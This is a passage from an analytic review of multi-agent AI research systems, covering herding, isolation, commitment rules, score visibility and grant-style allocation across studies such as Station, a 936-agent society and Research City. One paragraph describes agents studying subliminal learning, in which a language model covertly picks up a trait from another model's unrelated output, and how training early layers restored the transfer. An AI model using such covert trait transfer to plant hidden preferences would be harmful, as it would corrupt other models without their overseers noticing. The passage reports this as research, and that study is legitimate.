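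The mix of models and styles addresses the shared prior, although different companies' models still resemble one another and half the agents here run on the same model. Isolation addresses herding by letting an agent test an idea before it learns what the others think, much as a sparse network does in Zollman's model. Limited lifetimes work against cumulative advantage because no agent can build up a reputation indefinitely. The 2025 version also limited every agent to two experiments at a time, so successful agents couldn't get more computing time than others.

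Lineages can keep an unpopular approach going after its first agent has left, but they can also undo a newcomer's isolation. In one 2025 run, the agents had to fit 32 circles into a square with the largest possible total radius. At the end of its life, an agent called Praxis III left a letter in which it told its successor, Praxis IV, to start from a saved copy of code by Cognito, another lineage, which held the group's record of 2.93653. Praxis IV could read the letter while the isolation rule still hid Cognito's own work.

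The letter also recommended methods from a third lineage, Verity, that Praxis III had failed to reproduce. Praxis IV put Verity's optimiser into Cognito's search and reached 2.93957, beating AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. This new record depended on inheriting a neglected method as well as the leader's.

Only the first generation is fully independent. If every agent in a 300-tick run lived for 150 ticks, the group would have just two periods of isolation, and the second generation could begin by reading its predecessors' notes.

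### Results on tasks with a score

Chung and Du used five agents, 50 ticks of isolation and lifetimes of 300 ticks. The group beat the previous best results on all five tasks, though sometimes narrowly. It solved 94.9% of levels in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, compared with 91.1% for the best earlier method of the same type. On a task that combines gene measurements from different batches of cells, it scored 0.5877 compared with 0.5867. Each result comes from the better of two runs, and scores varied a lot between runs. These results show that a group with isolation and lineages can do well, but not that either feature helped, because Chung and Du didn't test the group with either one removed.

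The agents' messages partly show how influence spread. In the gene-measurement task, Praxis II decided at tick 353 that small changes to the leading method had stopped working, and posted three bolder ideas on the forum. Two other agents replied, both most interested in the third idea, and one announced that it was ending its own alternative after a disappointing result. But agents were still using Praxis II's code for the second idea more than 1,000 ticks later, and the final best method relied on it.

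If the group had followed the replies, it might have neglected its most useful idea. Short lifetimes also did not end an agent's influence, since one agent's code shaped the group's work for several generations after that agent had gone.

The 2025 version also had a rule for escaping a plateau. If the best score hadn't improved for about 100 ticks, Station told every agent to reread the archive, abandon the leading method and build on something simpler. In a run on modelling RNA, this prompted one agent to invent a new way of encoding positions in a sequence. Its version fell short of the record, but another agent developed the idea into the group's best method 100 ticks after the announcement. This one case is encouraging, but nobody has compared runs with and without the rule.

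Mixing models doesn't guarantee that agents will challenge one another. Chung and Du also ran Station for 700 ticks with no task, using five different models from four companies. The agents noticed that the same action used varying numbers of tokens. This happened because Station added other agents' public messages to each agent's input, but the agents decided that Station was alive and had a metabolism. They began taking turns to be active, which reduced the number of messages and therefore the fluctuations, and they treated this as confirmation. Chung and Du found no conflicts between the agents. Two further runs without a task also converged on the subject of consciousness.

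These agents had few experimental results to check their ideas against. They did make a prediction that came true, but they still drew the wrong conclusion because none of them pressed a rival explanation.

### Holding agents to a direction

On tasks with a score, the plateau rule pushes agents away from a method they have stuck with for too long. On tasks without a score, Du and Chung worried about the opposite problem, that agents might give up on hard questions too early and move to easier ones. Researchers call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

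The first remedy is a Supervisor, an agent that enforces commitments. After its isolation period, each agent sends the Supervisor a proposal that names a direction, explains why human researchers would care about it, and promises at least 60 ticks of work. The Supervisor checks on most agents every ten ticks. It is not allowed to suggest directions, and it is instructed to approve most proposals but reject almost every request to change direction early. An agent that reports bugs or negative results has to fix them or try another version of the same idea. Each agent spends 20 ticks in isolation and at least 60 on each direction, so it has time for about two directions in its life.

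The second remedy, Meta Reflection, is a self-review every 50 ticks. Station switches the agent to GPT-5.5 for three turns and prompts it to assess its past work as an outside human expert would. Station picks each review's theme at random from a list of eleven, including overclaiming, long-term planning and changing direction too quickly. Only two themes directly address whether the agent is following a trend, so if all themes are equally likely, fewer than one review in five will focus on this on average.

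Commitment protects against herding for longer than isolation does, because a committed agent can't switch to another agent's direction when that direction succeeds. But it doesn't stop agents with a shared prior from choosing similar directions to begin with. Proposals must cite at least five archive papers, if there are that many, which ties them to what the group already knows. The Supervisor's instructions give it no reason to reject a proposal for duplicating another agent's, so two agents that choose the same direction would both have to stay with it for 60 ticks.

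### Rediscovering withheld findings

To test the new version, Du and Chung took three recent papers and divided each one's main findings into 10 to 12 claims. They gave the agents each paper's question and the materials for studying it, but withheld the findings and turned off web access. The first paper is about whether a network trained to play Sokoban forms internal plans, the second is about whether a language model's outputs have simple structure, and the third is about how recurrent networks, which process inputs one step at a time, store information about time.

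After 300 ticks, a separate agent combined the group's findings into a report, and GPT-5.5 counted how many of the original claims the report stated and supported with evidence. In a check on the Sokoban task, a human expert agreed with 64 of GPT-5.5's 66 judgements.

Du and Chung compared Station with two centralised systems. AI Scientist-v2 uses a central search procedure to decide which experiments to develop further, and in Codex Multiagent-v2 a root agent assigns work to the other agents. The table gives the share of claims recovered, averaged over three runs. The range for AI Scientist-v2 covers separate versions built on GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini.

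| Subject | Station, 300 ticks | Station, 100 ticks | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in Sokoban | 75.8% | 72.4% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 40.7% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

More computing doesn't explain Station's lead. Du and Chung ran the other systems until their experiments had taken at least as long as Station's did on average. By tick 100, Station had also written no more text than Codex Multiagent-v2 typically did on the first two tasks, and it was already far ahead.

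Station's decentralised design may be part of the explanation. On the Sokoban task, the centralised systems chose early on to look for unsuitable things inside the network, which hampered their later analyses. A group whose agents choose separately is less exposed to one bad early choice. But Du and Chung do not credit decentralisation, because the systems also differ in their mix of models and in how they organise research. Some of the models may also have seen the Sokoban paper in training, although the centralised systems used the same models and recovered little of it.

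### How much did commitment contribute?

Du and Chung repeated the Sokoban task without the Supervisor or the self-reviews, and recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, a loss of about two of the 11 claims. The drop was pronounced for claims about interventions, in which researchers alter the network's internal plan and see whether its behaviour changes. These experiments build on first finding where the plan is stored, and agents without the Supervisor and self-reviews were less likely to go on to run them.

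This is reasonable evidence that the two additions help when combined, especially because the group without them had more researchers. Only a GPT agent can become Supervisor, and the Supervisor can't run experiments or publish papers. Station has one GPT agent at a time, so appointing it leaves five researchers from two model families.

The experiment doesn't show which addition helped, and no experiment has measured the separate effect of the newcomer rule or the model mix. Even without the additions, Station recovered three times as many claims as the best centralised system on this task, so most of its lead there must come from something else. That could be isolation, mixed models, lineages, the shared archive or better instructions.

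The evidence that agents became more persistent is weaker. The average project already lasted 55.5 ticks without the additions, compared with 67.0 with them. Du and Chung also report that 71.7% of 92 self-reviews led to experiments that deepened or checked the agent's existing direction. But the Supervisor would have stopped most agents from doing anything else, and there is no comparison with what agents did without a recent review.

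Average recovery rose by only 1.5 percentage points over the last 200 ticks. It should have risen more if long commitments were producing deeper findings. On the language-model task, the agents had recovered 18.5% of the claims about practical uses of the structure by tick 100, and the figure was the same at tick 300. They may have made other discoveries in that time that this test wouldn't count.

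### Different agents, the same easy questions

The additions did not fix the streetlight effect. In the recurrent network study, the original paper explains how the networks represent the passage of time and forget old information. The agents often worked on improving the networks' memory instead, which gave them a convenient score to raise. They recovered over half of the claims about how networks divide limited memory, but only 7.4% of those about how nonlinear networks suddenly forget.

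Mixing models is a poor defence against this because the attraction comes partly from the task. An experiment with a clear score is easier to plan and defend than an open-ended explanation, whichever model does the planning. Human scientists have the same weakness, so there is little reason to expect a third or fourth language model to be free of it.

Du and Chung asked an author of the Sokoban paper to rate the 24 of the agents' research proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 18 of them only 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about how the network plans.

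This is one person's opinion, and authors may undervalue questions unlike their own. Chung also co-wrote the Sokoban paper, though that connection would more likely have made the expert generous. The figure means that varied proposals can share a weakness that entropy wouldn't detect, but not that three-quarters of all the agents' work was poor, because it leaves out the proposals that overlapped with the paper.

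### One Supervisor and one reviewing model

Station's safeguards also concentrate influence in a single Supervisor, which decides whether any agent may change direction early. The GPT agent that publishes a paper automatically becomes Supervisor, and Station then greatly extends its lifetime. The agent with the most authority is therefore the least constrained by the lifetime limit that stops other agents from gaining lasting influence.

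The Supervisor has less power than a planner because it can't choose what anyone studies, but only its instructions enforce that limit. In Chen and colleagues' study, collaborators rarely questioned an agent that the prompt had put in charge. Du and Chung don't measure whether Station's agents adjust their proposals to suit the Supervisor.

The self-reviews may have a stronger influence on the agents' ideas. Depending on the theme, GPT-5.5 suggests new ideas, chooses a smaller problem to solve, or writes a 60-tick plan for the agent to copy into its standing instructions. The Supervisor may do none of these things. Du and Chung use GPT-5.5 for every review because they found GPT agents more rigorous and more neutral about the value of research. That may be a good reason, but having the Claude and Gemini agents regularly take advice from the same model reduces the benefit of using different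 models. Rotating the reviewing model would be easy to test.

GPT-5.5 also writes and runs the code for every experiment, so one recurring coding mistake could mislead every lineage, whichever model its agents run on.

The final report can narrow the group's work again. In the study of recurrent networks, reports recovered 25.9% of the claims about sudden forgetting at tick 100 but only 7.4% at tick 300. Published papers stay in the archive, so the later reports probably left out findings that earlier ones had included. The agent that writes the report is instructed to tell one coherent story and may omit minor observations. A line of inquiry could therefore continue through the whole run and still be missing from the final report.

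### When commitment pays

Du and Chung argue for commitment because difficult research often looks unsuccessful at first. A negative result may come from a bug, and a deep explanation takes several steps, each of which may seem less rewarding than starting something new. One of the self-review prompts cites Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on neural networks for years before most researchers took them seriously. The example is a little misleading, because researchers who persisted just as stubbornly with ideas that failed are much less well known.

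In another Station project, agents studied subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait, such as a preference for cats, from another model's apparently unrelated output. The transfer failed when they trained many adjustable values throughout the network, but the agents persisted and found that training only the early layers restored it. When Du and Chung repeated the experiment, the model's preference for cats was 30% with this change and 4% without it, and the method also worked for four other animals.

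But poor settings may have partly caused the puzzle that started this work. Du and Chung cite later work by Feng, who found that the failure disappears with enough data and a learning rate tuned to the number of parameters. An agent committed to explaining a pattern may be less inclined to check whether it still appears in a fairer test.

Whether commitment helps depends on how reliably an early failure indicates a bad direction. Suppose an agent has 120 ticks, one direction in four is good, and a good direction needs 60 ticks to produce a result. An agent that always commits for 60 ticks can try two directions and has a 44% chance of finding a good one. Another agent abandons any direction that looks bad after ten ticks, as 90% of bad directions do.

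If good directions also look bad 80% of the time, early results are nearly useless, and an agent that gives up quickly succeeds only 25% of the time. If good directions look bad just 30% of the time, that agent's success rate rises to 62%, and forcing it to commit does real damage. In Anthropic's April experiment, agents tied to specific ideas wasted computing time after the first bad signs. Station's agents are less constrained because they choose a general direction and can try different methods within it.

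Holding agents to their directions is especially wasteful when the useful evidence comes from another agent. Suppose one agent shows at tick 40 that a signal two others are studying is an artefact of the test. Those two may still have most of their 60 ticks left, and the Supervisor's instructions are to keep them on their direction unless continuing is impossible. A third of the group's agents would then keep studying a signal already shown to be an artefact. A better rule might let an agent leave its direction early if it can cite a published result that undermines it, but not just because its own first experiments failed.

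## A society of 936 AI scientists: visible scores and crowding around an early leader

Station hides all of the group's work from newcomers. A designer could hide less, for example by letting agents read about one another's methods but not see their scores. In *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues tested the effect of visible scores as part of a much larger experiment.

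### The twelve-week experiment

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment that began with one laboratory, grew to five and then to 35, and included 936 agents. Human operators chose the research topics, hardware and budgets, and left the coding and writing to the agents. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted 936 studies to a shared preprint server and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

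*936 AI Agents Ran Their Own Scientific Community for Three Months* (Blizovsky, 2026) reports studies ranging from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical research. But the operators set the topics, so this range is little evidence of how widely the agents would have spread out if they had chosen topics themselves.

Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. Designers need this comparison, but Maier doesn't give group sizes or effect sizes, explain how the researchers measured crowding, or say whether the agents' final results suffered. The crowding could therefore have been a failure or a sensible move away from worse methods. The trials are evidence that visible scores can cause crowding among research agents, but they don't show how much a swarm would gain by hiding scores.

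### Songs with visible download counts

The classic human experiment on this question is Music Lab, the 2006 study by Salganik, Dodds and Watts that Hashemi and colleagues adapted for language models. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could download any of 48 songs by unknown bands. Each of the study's two experiments had nine separate "worlds". Eight showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and the ninth showed no counts. The first experiment arranged the songs in a random grid, while the second listed them in order of downloads.

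All eight worlds started from zero with the same songs, so the researchers could watch the same market develop eight times. They measured unpredictability by averaging the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 2% of downloads in one world and 8% in another adds a difference of six percentage points. If quality alone decided success, the differences would be close to zero.

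Visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable, and the sorted list strengthened both effects. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could rank almost anywhere. A research swarm might likewise reject hopeless methods reliably but settle on one of several reasonable ones by luck.

Hashemi and colleagues found that people drifted back towards the songs' own appeal, but the drift was only partial. The correlation between a song's popularity and its appeal in the world without counts rose from 0.63 in the first half of the first experiment to 0.77 in the second half. With the sorted list, it rose from 0.58 to 0.66. This recovery requires some people to keep trying unpopular songs. When Hashemi and colleagues let each language-model agent examine 12 songs instead of four, herding decreased but did not disappear. Requiring research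 agents to read several competing results before choosing one might therefore help without hiding anything.

High download counts attract more downloads, much as votes attract more votes in the urn model. A test score measures the method itself, but it also improves as more agents tune the method, so after a few days a leaderboard partly reflects which methods received the most work.

Even a single agent can settle on an early leader. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent chose which of two peers should do a task in each of 50 rounds. In most of the 30 runs, it settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one. A standard exploration algorithm mostly chose the better peer but occasionally tried the other. Showing early scores to language-model agents is therefore risky, because they may not change their choice when later, better evidence arrives.

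### How much of the work was new

The largest topic in the 936-agent experiment was continual learning, or teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' 125 main studies on it with 166 papers from major conferences. Maier reports that 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. 76% of the human papers proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built.

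This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had filtered the agents' studies that way. A second comparison matched 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models, which didn't know who had written each paper, rated the agents' work only 0.39 points lower for novelty on a ten-point scale, and about two points higher for rigour. However, language models that judged papers only from their text did badly elsewhere in the experiment, so the small novelty gap may not be reliable either.

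Low novelty is also different from low diversity, since a hundred agents could diagnose a hundred different problems without inventing anything. Negative results came to earn the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited them just as often. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Equal credit for negative results makes it safer to leave the leading method and preserves evidence about the alternatives, but it may also have encouraged diagnosis by making it a safer choice than an ambitious new method.

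Citation chains in the community were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. This suggests that the agents seldom built on one another's work over several steps, but it doesn't show whether one study dominated. Every chain would have one link if a hundred studies all cited the same early paper and nothing else, or if they formed fifty unrelated pairs. Detecting agent dominance would require measuring the share of citations or follow-up experiments that went to the most popular work.

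### Reviewers with the same blind spots

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded the Journal of Agent Research, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the weakness, but the referees couldn't tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

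Testing the referees' criticisms with code was much more informative. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the submitted data. The tests overturned the study's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones.

Maier says many agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model families. If reviews steer the group's attention, adding reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. If two-thirds of the available reviewers run on Claude and an editor picks three at random, at least two of the three will run on Claude about 74% of the time.

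Törnberg's MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents, draws reviewers from different model families where possible. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that its agents must write adequate reviews to earn the right to publish. Different models can still share mistakes, so a review panel should also run the submitted code whenever it can.

### Ten teams of ten

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested a compromise between full sharing and hiding every result from every agent, in which agents share within small teams but not between them. The tasks included speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal mathematical proofs. Each agent ran on a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours, and could have its work scored at any time. Each team shared a forum and had no manager or assigned roles.

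The best of ten separate teams of ten agents beat the best of 100 isolated agents on 10 of 12 tasks. The average advantage was 27%. On one proof task, the teams scored 54.8 points and the isolated agents 19.0. Ten agents that shared a forum also beat the best of ten isolated agents on eight tasks, so total isolation hurts performance even in small groups.

On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues ran very large teams, sharing within the ten separate teams beat sharing among all 100 agents by 8% to 30%. On two of those tasks, the single team of 100 even scored below the best of 100 isolated agents. They explain that copying helps a small team but makes a large one converge. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted an agent's new best solution within ten minutes.

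Their statistical model shows that separate teams would have an advantage even if large teams didn't converge. If the scores of independent teams follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* teams is

μ + a_N σ

where a_N is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one team and about 1.54 for ten. On a task called Graph Node Classification, teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. A single team of 100 gets only one draw. It would have to average 13 points more than a team of ten just to keep up.

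The 8–30% gap therefore combines the effect of having more independent attempts with any damage from crowding. Scores also fell on all four tasks when single teams grew from 64 to 100 agents, which is better evidence of damage. But Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each large size, and in teams of 64 and 100 the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so the agents may have missed useful older work as well as crowded around the leader. Large teams don't always get stuck, since two teams of 50 achieved the maximum score on Graph Node Classification. The agents shared notes and solutions as well as scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the scores.

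### When a public leader helped

Agents on EinsteinArena, an open platform, can see almost everything. For each mathematical problem, they can view the leaderboard, download the best solutions, read a discussion board and run the scoring program themselves. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 new records on 15 problems in about two months.

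One problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years before recent work raised it to 593. On the platform, agents tried to fit 594 spheres and received a penalty for any overlap.

An agent called Gradient found an arrangement with a penalty of 0.156, and several others spent a long time making small improvements to it. Then Alpha Omega Agents submitted a different arrangement with a penalty of 0.0119. Other agents switched to that one and reduced the overlap further. An agent called KawaiiCorgi then found a more efficient way to optimise the arrangement, noticed that most of the products describing the spheres' relative positions were close to whole numbers, and made those exactly whole. This gave a valid solution with 594 spheres. Bianchi and colleagues later had agents extend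 the method to 604 spheres.

The agents first crowded around a mediocre leader. Copying a better one later helped them finish the solution, but the breakthrough came from a submission that abandoned the leading arrangement. Nobody ran the same competition with hidden scores, so we don't know whether visible scores sped up or delayed the breakthrough.

On another problem, almost all the progress came from refining the leading solution. Several agents improved one family of solutions, which used 100,000 intervals to approximate a function. An agent then increased the best one to 400,000 intervals and raised the record to 0.9626. The record had been 0.9610 before the platform opened. Some other records improved by much less. One circle-packing result, for example, rose from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255.

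Several features make open scores safer on EinsteinArena than in many research swarms. Scoring is exact or nearly so, and a new leader must win by a minimum margin, so luck rarely creates a false leader. People build and register their own agents, so the group is more varied than a set of copies of one model. Agents can also test ideas privately with the public scoring program and submit only good results, so an unusual approach can develop for days before a score appears on the leaderboard. Bianchi and colleagues still warn that the leaderboard may favour quick gains over directions that take longer to produce results.

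### When to reveal scores

Delaying when agents see each other's scores can help more when early scores are noisier. Suppose two agents work on different methods and have 20 experiments each. The methods' true scores are 60 and 65, but individual results vary around them with a standard deviation of five points. When the agents see each other's average scores, both commit permanently to whichever method is ahead.

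| Experiments by each agent before scores are visible | Chance that the worse method is ahead | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 51 points |
| 4 | 8% | 33 points |
| 9 | 2% | 47 points |

The loss is five points for every experiment spent on the worse method. If the agents compare scores too early, both may spend almost all their time on that method, and if they compare too late, one of them keeps using it long after there is enough evidence to switch. If scores were exact and tuning didn't improve the methods, one experiment each would be enough, and waiting longer would be wasteful. A method that starts slowly needs a longer delay even if scores are exact.

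An experiment with people supports occasional sharing. In 2018 Bernstein, Shore and Lazer had groups of three solve route-planning puzzles. People who never saw one another's answers found the best route more often than people who always saw them, but gave worse answers on average. Groups that saw answers only at intervals did well on both measures. A research swarm could release its scores in batches, as the Research City proposal would do through periodic conferences.

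Hiding success can also leave agents with too little information to make a good choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested this on a task where nine agents had to choose how to complete their jobs. Without a record of earlier successes, between 0% and 19% chose one particular option, depending on the layout of the task. With the record, all of them crowded onto that option in every run. They completed six jobs, up from between two and four without the record, but could have completed eight.

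Delays also slow the spread of useful fixes. Zhou and colleagues report that all four agents in the Athanor campaign adopted one agent's improvement to the training procedure within six hours of its first use. Hiding results leads agents to repeat work, as when five of the six isolated AutoScientists agents made the same early change.

A swarm can reduce that repetition by showing what agents plan to do, even while it hides their scores. A shared log of results isn't enough. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a CORAL run in which two agents built the same two features within 13 minutes of each other. They could read about completed attempts but couldn't reliably tell what the other was about to try. Public plans may also lead agents to follow a popular idea before anyone has tested it, so the software should probably let an agent reserve an experiment without showing how many others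 favour that approach.

Giving agents different jobs may make it unnecessary to hide scores. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared isolation, sharing, and sharing with specialised roles in groups of four agents trying to make graphics-chip programs faster. Sharing alone had mixed results, but sharing with roles produced the fastest program in all seven comparisons. On one task, sharing alone produced a program about 13% slower than isolation did, while sharing with roles produced one 25% faster. The experiment didn't measure diversity, so the roles may have helped for another reason, such as better instructions for each agent.

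Hiding scores is also hard to enforce when agents can talk freely. An agent in one of those 229 chat rooms could announce its result, and the others could start copying its work before the official scores were released.

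## Research City: dividing computing power by proposals and review

Even if a swarm hides its scores, a leader can take over by winning most of the computing power. Research City, which Asaria and colleagues described in October 2026, addresses this by making labs compete for a fixed computing budget, much as scientists apply to a funder. Nobody assigns the labs tasks. Asaria and colleagues call the result a "society" and reserve "swarm" for groups without such rules.

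### How a call works

The main actors are principal investigators, persistent agents that each have their own memory, research approach and tolerance for risk. They belong to labs, and each lab has a short mandate. A human "mayor" controls a single pool of credit, counted in dollars of computing. One funding round has four steps:

1. The mayor sends a call to selected labs, stating a topic, a budget and a time limit.
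2. Every principal investigator in those labs either writes a proposal or declines in writing, arguing against doing the work. The system keeps these refusals.
3. Three judges score each proposal independently. One asks whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. Each call's budget pays for its top-ranked proposals, and whatever is left over goes back into the pool.

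A funded investigator directs around a hundred agents, which work through a fixed sequence of stages, so a few hundred principal investigators and their agents make up a population of about ten thousand researchers.

Each investigator also has a role. Mavericks propose risky work, followers extend directions that already show results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. Skeptics compete for the same credit as everyone else and never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check. Labs present their results only at periodic conferences, which gives them time to test different approaches before they see which one is ahead.

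A grant of computing power protects a line of inquiry against herding until it runs out, because the lab keeps the grant whatever other labs find. But a maverick has to win the grant first, and the judges may prefer safer work. In the first rounds, the method and value judges' average scores were within a point of each other, while the boldness judge's average for the same proposals was about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. Asaria and colleagues say that either bold proposals are scarce or the boldness judge is too harsh, and that rescoring the proposals with a modified judge would show which explanation is right.

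The low boldness scores may matter less than they seem to, because if the panel averages its three scores, taking 12 points off every boldness score doesn't change the ranking. A bigger concern is that two of the three judges reward solid work. A cautious proposal that scores 85 for method, 85 for value and 65 for boldness averages 78.3, and so beats a daring one that scores 75, 75 and 80 and averages 76.7.

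### Convergence on one technique

The labs filed about 150 proposals over several calls, and a few tens of them won grants. The mayor's first direction was to improve the pretraining of language models (their initial training on large amounts of text), and the call named no technique. The labs read the literature and proposed to study "growth", which means building a model from a smaller trained one instead of from scratch. The city's work then converged on growth.

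One of the first funded labs measured a small gain from growth, but couldn't tell whether the computing used to train the small model should count against the budget. A lab that had taken no part in the early work later proposed to rebuild the whole experiment and count that computing. It found a much larger advantage. The grown model reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, a gap far larger than the chance variation between training runs. Other labs that tested the claim did not all agree, so the mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

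This may have been a sensible choice rather than a collapse. The labs did more than repeat a popular idea. They questioned how the first lab had counted its costs, and they published negative results. Growth may also turn out to be valuable. Asaria and colleagues suspect that a planner would have had to know in advance that the accounting was the problem, whereas the city could fund a lab that had noticed it.

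The labs chose growth before any of them had run an experiment on it, so the city's own evidence can't explain the choice. A shared prior, reinforced by reading the same literature, is a more likely cause. The mayor then wrote each later call for proposals in response to the labs' papers, which narrowed the topic further. The labs were still able to work on other topics, and they proposed work unrelated to growth when a later call named no direction.

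This looks more like early convergence than selection among tested alternatives, though it may still have been a good choice. Asaria and colleagues don't report how many of the first proposals concerned other techniques or how the judges scored them. Giving the best of those proposals the same computing budget would test the alternatives more fairly.

Nobody has compared Research City with an unorganised swarm either. Asaria and colleagues list this comparison as their first open problem and say a swarm and a planner could receive the same calls and credit. They plan to measure how varied the funded projects are, among other things. They are also evaluating their own product, since the city runs on Primus, a research tool from their start-up. In BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research with new AI tool Primus*, the start-up says Primus produced 30 research papers in 30 days.

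### Review and reputation with 16 agents

Part of the design has one controlled precedent. Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, introduced AScience, a framework for agents that choose their own questions about large datasets. They tested it on data from three kinds of cancer, using 16 agents that all ran on GPT-4o but had different research styles and areas of expertise.

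In each of 40 rounds, every agent wrote a report on something it had found. Two other agents reviewed each report for originality and rigour, and a separate agent compared related reports. The best half entered a shared archive. Acceptances and citations raised an agent's public reputation. In the comparison group, 16 agents had the same computing budget but worked alone, without access to the archive.

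An expert rated the top 25 findings from each group, and the connected agents scored higher for both novelty and quality. Almost half of the isolated agents' findings overlapped substantially, so the researchers had to remove duplicates to get 25 distinct ones. The connected agents' top 25 contained no duplicates.

Sharing increased diversity here, whereas it reduced diversity in Zollman's model and in Brackbill and Centola's experiment, probably because repeating a finding brought little reward. Agents could search the archive to see what others had done, and reviewers marked down unoriginal work. The isolated agents had the same prior and could not tell that they were repeating one another.

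The duplicate count probably exaggerates the difference, because reviewers who penalise repetition also keep repeated findings out of the top 25. But when Liu and colleagues mapped the groups' findings by similarity, they found that the isolated agents drifted towards a narrow set of topics and genes while the connected ones spread out.

The experiment can't show whether review or reputation was responsible, because the comparison group lacked both the archive and the list of other agents. A plain searchable archive might have worked equally well. It also doesn't test grants, because AScience reviews work after agents have done it, while Research City's judges decide which work gets done.

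Early on, the same pairs of agents often worked together, but collaborations later centred on particular agents, which may be a sign of concentration. Liu and colleagues interpret this shift as the network adapting to new areas of inquiry. They don't report the most cited agent's share of citations, which would help show whether it dominated.

### Early winners and lotteries

Evidence from human science supports Asaria and colleagues' concern about cumulative advantage in funding. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied recent PhDs in the Netherlands who had applied for a €250,000 grant. The funder ranked applicants by score and applied a strict cutoff, so those just above and just below it were nearly identical.

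Over the next eight years, applicants who narrowly won the first grant received more than twice as much further funding as those who narrowly missed it, a difference of about €180,000 excluding that grant. The winners' publications and citations did not rise sharply compared with the losers', so better measured output doesn't explain the difference in funding.

Part of the difference arose because only 40% of the losers applied for the next major grant, compared with 59% of the winners. The grant went to 10% of the losers and 26% of the winners, which implies success rates of about 25% and 44% among those who applied.

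Research City could reproduce either effect. If judges see reputations, they may favour past winners. An investigator also keeps a record of its proposals, and a long list of rejections might make it more likely to decline the next call. The mayor could check for this by comparing how often narrow winners and narrow losers decline later calls.

Hiding reputations from the judges would be the simplest remedy for the first effect, but it would also hide useful information. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that some advantage for past winners is reasonable if they really are better. When the judges can see reputations, Asaria and colleagues would add a lottery among proposals close to the funding line.

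The British Academy already awards its small research grants by lottery among applications that its fellows judge to meet a quality threshold. According to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*, the Academy extended the scheme to 2028 after applicants, winners and their universities became more diverse. That is encouraging, but more diverse people and institutions need not bring a wider range of ideas.

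A lottery can't correct a shared prior, because on average it funds ideas in the same proportions as they appear in the draw. Suppose 15 proposals near the funding cutoff compete for five grants, and 12 of them are about growth. On average, four of the five grants will go to growth, and there is a 26% chance that all five will. If the mayor wants at least one alternative tested, reserving a grant for it is more reliable.

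### Cheap proposals and false identities

Writing a grant proposal takes a human weeks, which limits the number of proposals. Agents have no such limit, and one small call in Research City drew close to a hundred proposals. Asaria and colleagues suggest an application fee, a cap on proposals per lab, or a quick first screening, but haven't chosen among them.

Fees, caps and quick screening could each reduce diversity. A fee paid in credit would favour labs that already have credit. A lab limited to a few proposals might submit only its safest idea, and a quick screening might remove unusual proposals first. Grouping near-identical proposals before the judges see them would be safer, because it reduces the reading without removing any ideas. Grouping matters even more in a lottery. If ten of the 20 proposals in the draw are versions of one lab's plan, that lab can expect half the grants.

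Törnberg's rule that agents must review before they can publish is another kind of fee. Operators would earn credits for adequate reviews and use them to submit work. Submissions that take longer to evaluate would require more credits. Törnberg warns that this may encourage superficial reviews and collusion, or shut out newcomers, and suggests that the reviews need reviewing too.

A cap per lab works only if one operator can't pose as several labs. This risk is small in Research City while its designers create all the agents, but it is greater on an open platform. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, 1.5 million agents registered within 72 hours. Weidener and colleagues cite security researchers who found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each. Votes decided which posts were most visible, so one operator could make a post look popular by having many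 agents vote for it.

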